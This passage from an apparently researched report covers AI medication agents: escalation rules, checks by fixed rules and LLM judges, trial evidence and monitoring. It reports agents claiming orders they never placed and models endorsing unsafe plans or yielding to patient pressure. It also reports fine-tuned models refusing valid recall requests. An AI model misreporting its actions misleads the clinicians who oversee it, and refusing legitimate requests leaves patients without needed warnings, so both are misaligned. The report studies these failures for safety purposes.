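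Voice assistants can help people who can't read a label, and Nayak and colleagues chose a speaker partly because it might suit older patients. But their oldest participant was 74, two years younger than the woman, and they excluded anyone who couldn't use the system independently. A person with poor sight still has to read the number on the insulin pen. A chatbot also can't fix difficulties with packaging, which 13 of the 36 older people in *Older Peoples' Adherence and Awareness of Changes in Drug Therapy after Discharge* had.

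The insulin trial admitted only English speakers, but *Perceptions and attitudes of pediatricians and families* lists a carer's mother tongue among the risk factors for medication errors with children at home. UpDoc's clearance allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin later. Each language needs its own safety test because a small mistake, such as reading the Spanish "once" (eleven) as the English word, can change a dose.

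## When an agent should ask, refuse or hand over

Much of the bad advice described so far came from systems that should have checked something or asked someone first. But stopping to ask has risks too, because a patient waiting for a doctor's answer may run out of tablets.

### Five possible responses

At each step, an agent can respond in one of five ways.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
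| Act | A clinician has already authorised this kind of action, and a mistake would do little harm | Renew the woman's atorvastatin |
| Ask | A missing fact could change the answer, and the patient or a record can supply it | Ask which painkillers she takes before renewing apixaban |
| Draft | The agent can work out a change, but a clinician has to judge it | Prepare a new insulin dose for her doctor to sign |
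| Refuse | The request rests on a mistake or would be unsafe | Decline to write "daily" on her methotrexate label |
| Escalate | The agent can't settle the question, or the patient may be in danger | Get urgent help if she has black stools while taking apixaban |

The agent should decide separately for each medicine whether to proceed, ask, refuse or hand over. If a patient requests all her renewals at once, a question about methotrexate should not delay her atorvastatin.

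An agent often needs to do more than refuse. For example, someone who asks for a "daily" methotrexate label may already have been taking the drug every day, so the agent should also tell a clinician immediately.

### Weighing a mistake against a delay

A simple rule for choosing between acting and escalating compares the expected harm of each. The agent should escalate when:

p × H > D + T

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong for this patient, and H is the average harm if a wrong action takes effect. D is the expected harm to the patient from waiting. T is the loss from using the clinician's time, including any harm to other patients who wait longer as a result.

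D can be large. In one case in the NHS study, the clinician warned that stopping a beta-blocker could lead to a fast heart rhythm and a hospital admission. The woman's bisoprolol is also a beta-blocker, and a missed renewal would stop it just as abruptly.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong about a 90-day renewal. The harm scores below are invented and use a scale where 1 is a mild side effect and 1,000 is a death.

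| | Atorvastatin | Apixaban, ten days' supply left | Apixaban, none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong renewal (H) | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm of renewing (2% × H) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harm of waiting two days (D) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clinician's time (T) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total cost of escalating (D + T) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Better choice | Renew | Escalate | Escalate |
| Escalate if p is above | 4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

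An agent with the same 2% doubt about both drugs is justified in renewing one and escalating the other. When the apixaban has run out, renewing and escalating are close, but if a pharmacist can give the patient three days' supply while the doctor decides, that is better than either because it avoids a gap in treatment. Assuming that harm is proportional to the length of the supply, three days of a wrong drug would add about 0.03 points of harm, for a total of about 0.23.

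Asking the patient questions can also change the agent's decision. If her replies about bleeding, painkillers and kidney tests reduced the chance of error to 0.5%, the expected harm of renewing her apixaban, which had run out, would fall to 0.25, and the agent could renew it.

The rule assumes that the clinician catches every mistake. If a rushed doctor caught only half of them, the expected loss from escalating the last case would be 0.8 plus half of 1.0, or 1.3, which is worse than renewing immediately. Escalation therefore helps only if the clinician has the time and information to do better than the agent.

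The hardest number to obtain is p. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often errors occur, so that about 2% of the renewals it rates as 2% likely to be wrong are wrong. A language model's own estimate may not measure the probability of error at all. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, six open-weight models had to give the probability that another agent's action was unsafe. Many gave a high number for actions they had just called safe, apparently because the number reflected their confidence in the verdict. Software that escalated cases with high numbers would have sent clinicians the cases that the models rated safest.

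It is safer to estimate p from measured error rates in similar cases and to have clinicians set the harm values for each drug group in advance.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested how often five models answered when they should have asked, expressed doubt, escalated or refused. The models received 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

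When a question lacked important details but contained no warning signs, the models went ahead anyway in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of cases, compared with only 5% to 36% when a question with missing details sounded urgent. Most requests for tablet refills sound harmless, so models are probably least likely to ask questions about them. The agents in PatientAgentBench fit this pattern, as they often processed refills without asking how the patient was.

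Some of these failures were mild. In one example, a patient described shaky hands, and Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Many patients would find that answer useful. But an agent with access to a pharmacy system can't hedge like this on a refill request, because the patient either gets the tablets or doesn't.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the patient's or clinician's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A safe answer would acknowledge the gap, ask a question or express suitable doubt. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer instead.

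| Model | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by three models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 looked much safer when it graded itself. All four grading models were probably too lenient. In a sample of 50 answers, they rated 16% to 34% as overconfident, while two independent clinicians rated 30% and 48% that way.

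The deletions were crude, and of the 33 different shortened messages in that sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. But the rate of overconfidence that the graders found was similar when Afrasyab counted only clinical questions that had lost important information.

Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain these results, because the same four models answered 92% to 96% of ordinary licensing-exam questions correctly. Afrasyab then replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the other answers is correct", and the models chose a wrong answer 6% to 18% of the time. Handler and colleagues also removed the right answer from such questions, but instead of adding an option to the list, they told models in the instructions that they could abstain. Their models chose a wrong answer 55% to 81% of the time.

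The two studies used different models and prompts, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that developers should take the easy precaution of including "ask the patient" and "send to a clinician" among the agent's tools, alongside "renew", rather than only mentioning them in the instructions.

Instructions help somewhat. Handler and colleagues used a safety prompt to instruct models to abstain, ask, escalate or refuse when appropriate, which cut inappropriate answers to the HealthBench questions by four to eight percentage points. The models didn't start asking questions when they already had enough information. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) includes a more specific prompt, which instructs the model to ask about missing information that could change the answer, state its assumptions, never invent facts about the patient and check the request for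 mistakes. All four models that used it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of the test.

Developers can also write rules for when to ask. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a pharmacy agent that helps customers choose an emergency contraceptive pill. If a customer mentions lactose intolerance and some of the pills contain lactose, the agent must ask how severe the intolerance is. The rules must also account for what customers leave out. Someone with asthma is unlikely to add that her inhaler contains a steroid, even if that matters. Such omissions are common, and according to *MedClarify* (2026), missing details can raise models' rate of diagnostic errors by 10 to 15 percentage points.

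### Requests that rest on a mistake

Sometimes the agent has all the information it needs, but the request makes no sense. *When helpfulness backfires* tested such requests with 50 pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug. Researchers asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write a letter warning people that one version had new side effects and telling them to take the other instead. The models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to see that the letter was absurd.

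| Model | Refusals out of 50, ordinary prompt | Refusals out of 50, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | At least 33 |

The improved prompt included permission to refuse and a reminder to recall how the two names were related. Permission alone raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o but barely affected the Llama models. With both hints, Llama-3-8B mostly refused without giving the right reason, so its refusals would not help a patient understand the problem.

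The reminder pointed to the fact the models needed, and the researchers note that nobody can write such a reminder for every possible mistake. But a medication agent's software can add reminders for brand names automatically, by looking up every drug in a request and inserting text such as "Eliquis contains apixaban" before the request reaches the model.

The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the right reason in 79 of them. Llama-3-8B's rose from 30 to 99, and it gave the right reason in 70. Their scores on general tests hardly changed.

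But the fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. Of 20 valid requests, half of them about real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini carried out 15 and Llama-3-8B carried out 12. The study describes this as a good balance. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault for a pharmacy that has to warn patients about a recall.

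Newer models still go along with dangerous requests. Handler and colleagues tested models on 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. Rates of inappropriate guidance ranged from 59% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 91% (DeepSeek R1), and from 51% to 82% with a safety prompt. One question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but still complied, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. An agent that mentions a danger in its notes but sends the prescription anyway gives the patient very little protection.

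Models can also give in to pressure from users. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which many models gave in the first time a user objected in a medical conversation. The weakest agents in PatientAgentBench likewise dropped a correct escalation when the patient resisted. Patients are free to decline help, but an agent that has just referred a medicine to a doctor for review should not then approve it because the patient insists.

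### False details and made-up drugs

An agent may also receive a plausible request that contains one false detail, such as an allergy copied from another patient's record. Omar and colleagues, in an experiment summarised in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), planted one invented detail in each of a set of clinical cases that doctors had checked. Under the ordinary prompt, six models repeated or elaborated on that detail in 50% to 82.7% of their answers. A warning in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

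*What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models had accepted a fictitious drug as real. About 79% contained facts about a real drug, often because the model had treated the invented name as another name for it. A misheard name could therefore lead to a dose that is normal for the wrong medicine, which would look correct to anyone who checked it against that medicine. Software should first look up every drug name in a drug dictionary and stop if it finds no match.

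Models also add false details themselves. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 on outpatient prescriptions from India. The models averaged between 0.7 and 1.0 false medication entries per reading. Most of these errors were in generic names, which the models had to infer because the prescriptions didn't include them.

### Seven rules for a medication agent

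These failures suggest some specific rules. The examples from the NHS study come from the cases that Normand and colleagues published.

| Rule | A failure it addresses | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the data are current | The NHS model added together two venlafaxine prescriptions and advised stopping both, although one had replaced the other | Ask the patient what she takes now |
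| Name the source of each list entry | Models in RxScribe Bench filled in generic names wrongly | Mark each entry as reported, prescribed, supplied or inferred |
| Find out why the patient takes a drug before stopping it | The NHS model advised stopping procyclidine, which was preventing movement problems caused by an antipsychotic | Require a recorded reason before drafting a stop order |
| Put the steps in a safe order | The NHS model recommended ramipril before home readings had confirmed high blood pressure | List what must happen before each change |
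| Consult the specialist who started a treatment | The NHS model recommended withholding methotrexate, without suggesting that anyone ask the rheumatologist first | Send proposed changes to that team |
| State what was not checked | Some agents in MedAgentBench rightly ordered nothing, but never looked up the blood test that justified this | Generate the list from the log of the agent's searches |
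| Report an action as done only if the record confirms it | Agents reported orders and refills that they had never submitted | Let the software write the confirmation |

The last two rules are the easiest to enforce because they don't depend on the model's judgement. They are also badly needed, as two open-weight agents in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* broke at least one safety rule in 25% of 1,260 runs, most often by skipping a blood test, placing a wrong order or claiming an action they hadn't taken. The confirmation should also repeat the details from the pharmacy or booking system, because even strong agents in PatientAgentBench sometimes gave patients the wrong appointment date.

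Some patients can't wait while an agent finds out why they take a drug and consults the specialist. If the woman develops mouth ulcers and a fever while taking methotrexate, she needs urgent care, and the decision about her next dose should not wait for a routine reply from the rheumatologist. For high-alert medicines, clinicians should therefore decide in advance which symptoms override these rules and whom the agent should contact.

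A good handover puts most of the rules into a few lines. For the woman's methotrexate, it might read:

> Methotrexate 15 mg weekly is on the practice list but missing from the discharge letter. The patient says the ward told her to stop "until you're better". She has not taken it since. Her blood count and kidney function have not been checked since discharge. Please decide whether she can restart, and when. Her usual day is Monday.

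The doctor can see where each fact came from, what is missing, what she has to decide and by when. A message that said only "possible methotrexate discrepancy, please review" would make her repeat the agent's work.

### Escalating too often

An agent that escalated every case would make no prescribing mistakes itself, but the people reviewing those cases would be more likely to make them. Suppose a practice receives 200 renewal requests a day, four of which have a real problem, and the agent escalates 60, including those four. If each takes three minutes to review, the doctor spends three hours on them and finds a problem in one of every 15. After a few weeks she may start approving them at a glance, as clinicians do with alerts.

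In the rule above, this raises the cost of the doctor's time and lowers the share of mistakes she catches, so each needless escalation makes the necessary ones less useful. Better detection only partly solves the problem when errors are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* estimates that if 1% of agents' actions contained an error, only a quarter of the warnings from its best model would be correct.

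Patients would probably adapt too. If the woman mentions ibuprofen and then waits two days for her apixaban, she might use another service next time or borrow tablets from a neighbour. She may also return to the agent and not mention the ibuprofen. The agent would then approve her renewal with more confidence despite having less information, and its escalation rate would appear to improve. A developer could look for this by comparing patients' answers before and after their first escalation.

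The agent can avoid some of these delays by asking one more question, or by sending the case to a pharmacist who can respond the same day. If the patient is about to run out, the handover should include a request for a short supply where that is safe and legal. Every escalation needs a named recipient and a deadline, after which the agent contacts someone else. Otherwise, a message can go unanswered and leave the patient without help while they still expect it.

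## Checking an agent's work before it reaches the patient

An agent can escalate only the cases it identifies as doubtful. If it is wrong about any other case, the mistake reaches the patient unless a fixed rule, a second model or a person catches it.

### Fixed rules

Software can check each order against a limit or a list before sending it. For the woman's medicines, it could block methotrexate orders for more than one dose a week, amoxicillin if her record lists a penicillin allergy, and any drug outside the agent's permitted list, no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is.

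But fixed rules don't account for context. A limit on insulin doses would catch an extra zero, but it would allow 20 units whether the patient was eating normally or not at all.

Missing data can make a rule fail. If a patient's weight isn't on record, a rule for apixaban that treats the blank as "over 60 kg" may let the wrong dose through. A rule should block the order whenever a fact it needs is missing or out of date, even though this sends more cases to clinicians. Dose limits should also cover a patient's total daily dose, because an agent might respond to a blocked order by submitting two smaller ones.

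A rule can block an agent's order outright, unlike most alerts, which doctors can override. Blocking works well for limits with almost no exceptions, such as giving methotrexate for arthritis no more than once a week. When exceptions are common, the rule should send the order to a pharmacist instead, or patients will go without drugs they need.

### People who check a machine's work

Most prescribers want a person to approve an AI system's prescriptions. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers. Only 23.5% supported AI renewals without a clinician's approval for low-risk drugs and patients without complex problems, and 5% or fewer supported them for high-risk drugs.

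Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But people check less well when software has already given them an answer, a problem called automation bias.

The clearest experiment on prescribing is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 senior medical students in Australia prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine dangerous for that patient. The students had no alerts for some patients and correct alerts for others. For the rest, the software missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

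| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students knew the alerts were sometimes wrong and had been told to check them against a drug reference built into the software. Interruptions and longer medication lists made no clear difference.

The 77.8% probably overstates the effect of a missing alert alone. Participants who had just removed a safe medicine because of a false alert may have thought they had found the error and stopped looking. The participants were also students, with an average age of 24.

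Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A medication agent that has been right for months would build trust in the same way.

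Some studies find a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. But the 560 include cases where the advice was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could overturn a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

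Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct suggestions.

Biro and colleagues ran the test that most closely resembles approving an agent's drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Of the physicians, 75% considered the drafts safe.

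The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Developers can therefore influence this bias by choosing what to show the reviewer and when to show it.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency of an early answer to pull later judgements towards it. It can affect even people who check carefully, because the first answer also influences what they look for. In the NHS medication reviews, the clinician saw the model's answers first, which seems to have raised agreement by about eight percentage points.

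One possible remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the model's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

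Deciding first therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group, so being pulled towards its answers raised the doctors' average. When an agent is mostly right, the main reason to have reviewers decide first is to catch its errors and measure how often they occur.

The trial also found that the model anchored on the doctor's answer, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor's answer was in its input, compared with 3% when it wasn't. A model that checks a doctor's prescription should therefore first work from the patient's record alone, then compare its result with the prescription in a separate step.

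Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answers with sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did.

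These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves. Someone already half-convinced by an answer may be more likely to think its source supports it. Still, a genuine source can easily mislead a reviewer about a medicine. For example, a guideline on reducing the dose of apixaban doesn't apply to a patient with only one of the required risk factors. The agent should show the guideline's conditions next to the patient's values.

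LaRocco and colleagues suggest withholding the recommendation when a model has seen too few similar patients, and listing the options when the evidence is divided. The prescribers they surveyed tended to prefer this. It would avoid anchoring prescribers to a recommendation where one is least justified, but the software would have to distinguish reliably between these two situations.

### Language models as judges

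A second language model can act as a judge of whether the agent's work is safe. The most detailed test of this with medication orders is Neda Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* from November 2026. It uses fault injection, which means planting known errors and counting how many a check finds.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks, 137 by real agents and 56 scripted. She made 416 copies with one error each and had six open-weight models judge the correct and faulty versions separately. Comparing the verdicts shows whether a model reacts to the error or just flags many runs.

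The judges' accuracy depended most on the evidence they were given. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and were no more likely to flag faulty ones. When they saw the agent's actions, the data returned by the health record and the agent's reasoning, false alarms fell to 6%, and they found most of the errors. The table compares the judges with a fixed-rule checker that used the full record.

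| Planted error | Number | Fixed rules | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Test result misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
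| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Misreported results were the hardest errors to catch. Most judges missed the same ones, so a majority vote did worse than the average judge. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. Showing judges the agent's reasoning lowered detection of these errors by 18 percentage points. Judges should therefore see the record and the agent's actions, but probably not its reasoning.

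MedGemma, the only medically trained judge, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges and the fixed rules caught all nine. MedAgentBench's own grading software, which has the reference answers, passed all 38 runs with a skipped blood test.

The fixed rules would probably do worse in a hospital, because Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors. The tasks were short, each faulty run had only one error, and the judges were much weaker than the best current models. The differences between types of error are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

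### Why judges overlook omissions

LLM judges are much worse at detecting missing information when nobody has specified what should be there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered something in others, then measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct version. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

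Neither rewording the prompt nor taking several votes solved the problem of missed omissions. Listing the facts in the conversation and checking whether the note contained each one helped. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. The other caught more, but still only 36.9%, and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

The judge in Ghafouri's study still detected 95% of skipped blood tests, probably because her tasks specified which result the order depended on, which gave it a definite step to look for. A medication agent's developers can do something similar by having software list every medicine in every source and requiring an answer for each (continued, changed, stopped or unexplained), rather than asking a judge whether anything is missing from a discharge list. This check would still miss the woman's ibuprofen, since it isn't in any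 source.

Omissions are common in commercial products too. A related audit by Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three AI note-taking products. The most common type of failure was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

It is unclear whether people are better at spotting omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing message drafts caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, but *For the record* cites simulations suggesting that omissions are especially hard to notice.

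### Why adding checks helps less than expected

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, only 1% will get past both, provided the checks are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error the first missed than any other error. In practice, some errors are hard for every check to catch, so more than 1% can get past both.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 errors are easy and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each check misses 82%. Each check then misses 100 errors overall, or 10%. The table assumes the checks don't influence each other.

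| Checks | Easy errors missed | Hard errors missed | Total missed | Predicted by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | Fewer than 1 | 67 | 68 | 10 |
| Three | Fewer than 1 | 55 | 55 | 1 |

The second check lets through nearly seven times as many errors as multiplying the checks' miss rates would predict, and the third catches very few more. Errors caused by a fact missing from the record are hard to catch with any check that relies on the record. Look-alike tablets are hard for both pharmacists and image recognition to tell apart.

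Checks can also influence each other. Suppose the students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues had software that warned about 900 of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions. At the error rates measured in the experiment, the students would let through about 153, made up of 75 that the software had correctly warned about and 78 of the 100 it had missed. Without the software they would miss 491, so it would still be well worth having. But they would catch only 22 of the 100 prescriptions the software missed, whereas they caught about half of all dangerous prescriptions when they had no alerts.

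Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. In Ghafouri's study, the best single judge flagged faulty runs at a rate 81 percentage points higher than correct runs, and combining all six judges raised that gap only to 85 points. But either the fixed rules or a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The rules missed 29% and the majority missed 13%, so if their misses were independent, 3.8% of errors would have escaped both, slightly more than the actual 3%. The rules caught the skipped tests that the judges missed, and the judges caught all the wrong codes. Every error that escaped both was a misreported test result.

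A hospital adding another check should therefore choose one that uses different information. A pharmacist who phones the woman can find out about the ibuprofen, while a third model reading the same record can't.

### What a trial without errors can prove

A staged trial starts with a clinician approving every decision and relaxes this as evidence builds up. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, which a simple formula can measure. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

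p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and p is the upper 95% confidence bound. The first two rows of the table match the sizes of the review phases in Utah.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit for the error rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that seriously harmed one patient in 2,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without seriously harming anyone. At 100,000 renewals a year, it would seriously harm about 50 people annually. A trial would need about 30,000 cases without a serious harm to show that such harms occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

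The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. The limit applies to all 250 renewals combined, so if only 30 of them were for apixaban, the error rate for apixaban could still be about 10%.

A trial of a few hundred cases can rule out frequent mistakes, but it provides little evidence about rare and severe ones. To guard against those, developers need to plant dangerous errors in test cases, limit which drugs the agent can handle, and keep looking for harm after the trial.

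### Why agreement with doctors is not enough

Most trials of this kind measure how often a doctor agrees with the system. When problems are rare, even a useless system can have a high agreement rate. If 2% of renewal requests have a problem, software that approves everything will agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and catch no problems. Developers should report agreement separately for cases the doctor would have refused.

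Even a better decision may not change what happens to the patient, as a trial in Kenya shows. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave half of 103 clinicians at Penda Health access to advice from GPT-4o. The earlier study at the same clinics had found fewer treatment errors.

The odds that experts rated a treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher when clinicians had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

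The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because treatment failures were rare. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Measuring agreement is much quicker and gives a useful early warning of bad decisions. But agreement is weak evidence that patients are safer, and researchers often don't go on to measure results for patients. Only five of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, did so.

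### When the model changes

Agweyu and colleagues note that their results apply to one version of a model. A new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. LaRocco and colleagues similarly criticize regulation for relying on evidence about the model at the time of approval rather than how it behaves now. Changes to the prompt, the drug database or the connection to the health record can matter as much as a new model version.

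After an update, the old version's 1,000 cases without an error are evidence for the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Developers can test this by running both on the same past requests and asking clinicians to review every case where the decisions differ. They should also run the old version twice to see how much its own decisions vary, since a model may give different answers to the same record, as in the NHS study. They should then repeat the tests with planted errors. For high-alert medicines, it would be sensible for a clinician to approve every decision again until the new version has its own track record.

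This is possible only if the system keeps a record of each decision, including the model version, the data it used, the rules that ran and anything the reviewer changed. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI. Without good records, a mistake like that can make it impossible to tell which decisions involved the model.

### Monitoring in use

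Random audits can find errors that nobody has reported, but small audits miss many of them. Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and gets ten wrong. A 5% audit covers 500 renewals and has only a 40% chance of including any of the ten. If all ten were among the month's 300 apixaban renewals, checking all 300 would take less work and include every error. A good audit checks every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of the rest, because errors also occur where nobody expects them.

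The auditors should not know what the agent or the first reviewer decided. For some cases, they should also phone the patient or look at the full record. The clinic can also plant errors in the approval queue to test whether its regular reviewers still notice them, as long as software prevents those orders from reaching a pharmacy.

Incident reports catch harm that someone has noticed and connected with the medicine. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants instead phoned every patient after three and 14 days, without knowing which group the patient was in. Two doctors independently judged each possible treatment failure, and a third settled disagreements. Serious events had to reach an independent safety board within 48 hours.

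A renewal service needs longer follow-up, because kidney damage or a bleed may take months to appear. It could check its patients' laboratory results and hospital admissions at three months and again at one year, and compare them with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

The safety board in Kenya could recommend suspending the trial, but clinicians made every treatment decision themselves. An agent that sends prescriptions lacks that protection, so its operator should decide in advance what will stop it. The conditions might look like this:

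| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe injury that the agent may have caused | Suspend renewals of that drug the same day and check similar patients |
| An order goes out despite breaking a fixed rule | Stop all automatic orders until engineers find the cause |
| An audit finds more errors than chance would explain | Have a clinician approve every case again |
| The connection to pharmacy or laboratory records fails | Send affected requests to a clinician |

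The third condition needs a numerical threshold. If auditors normally find two errors a month, chance alone would produce six or more about once in 60 months, so six would be a reasonable threshold. A single fatal error should also meet the condition, whatever the average.

Stopping the agent is also risky, because patients who depend on it may run out of medicine. The operator needs clinicians who can take over at short notice and a list of which patients will run out first.

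## Medical-device rules, prescribing law and liability

Operators of AI systems can choose their own checks and stopping rules, but the law determines which safeguards are compulsory and who pays when they fail. In the United States, device law covers whether a product is safe and effective enough to sell, and the FDA enforces it nationally. Licensing law, mostly a state matter, covers who may prescribe, and liability law covers compensation for injured patients. FDA clearance doesn't entitle software to prescribe, and Utah's permission to renew prescriptions doesn't exempt a product from device law.

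### Four conditions for an exemption

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted clinical decision support that meets four conditions. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets those conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A product that would fail |
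|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or test instruments | A tool that looks for low glucose in a continuous sensor's readings |
| Medical information | It works with information about the patient or with medical knowledge, such as guidelines | A tool that relies on data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| Clinician as user | It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement | An app that tells a patient how much insulin to inject |
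| Independent review | The clinician can check the basis of a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software | A tool that recommends an antidote in an emergency |

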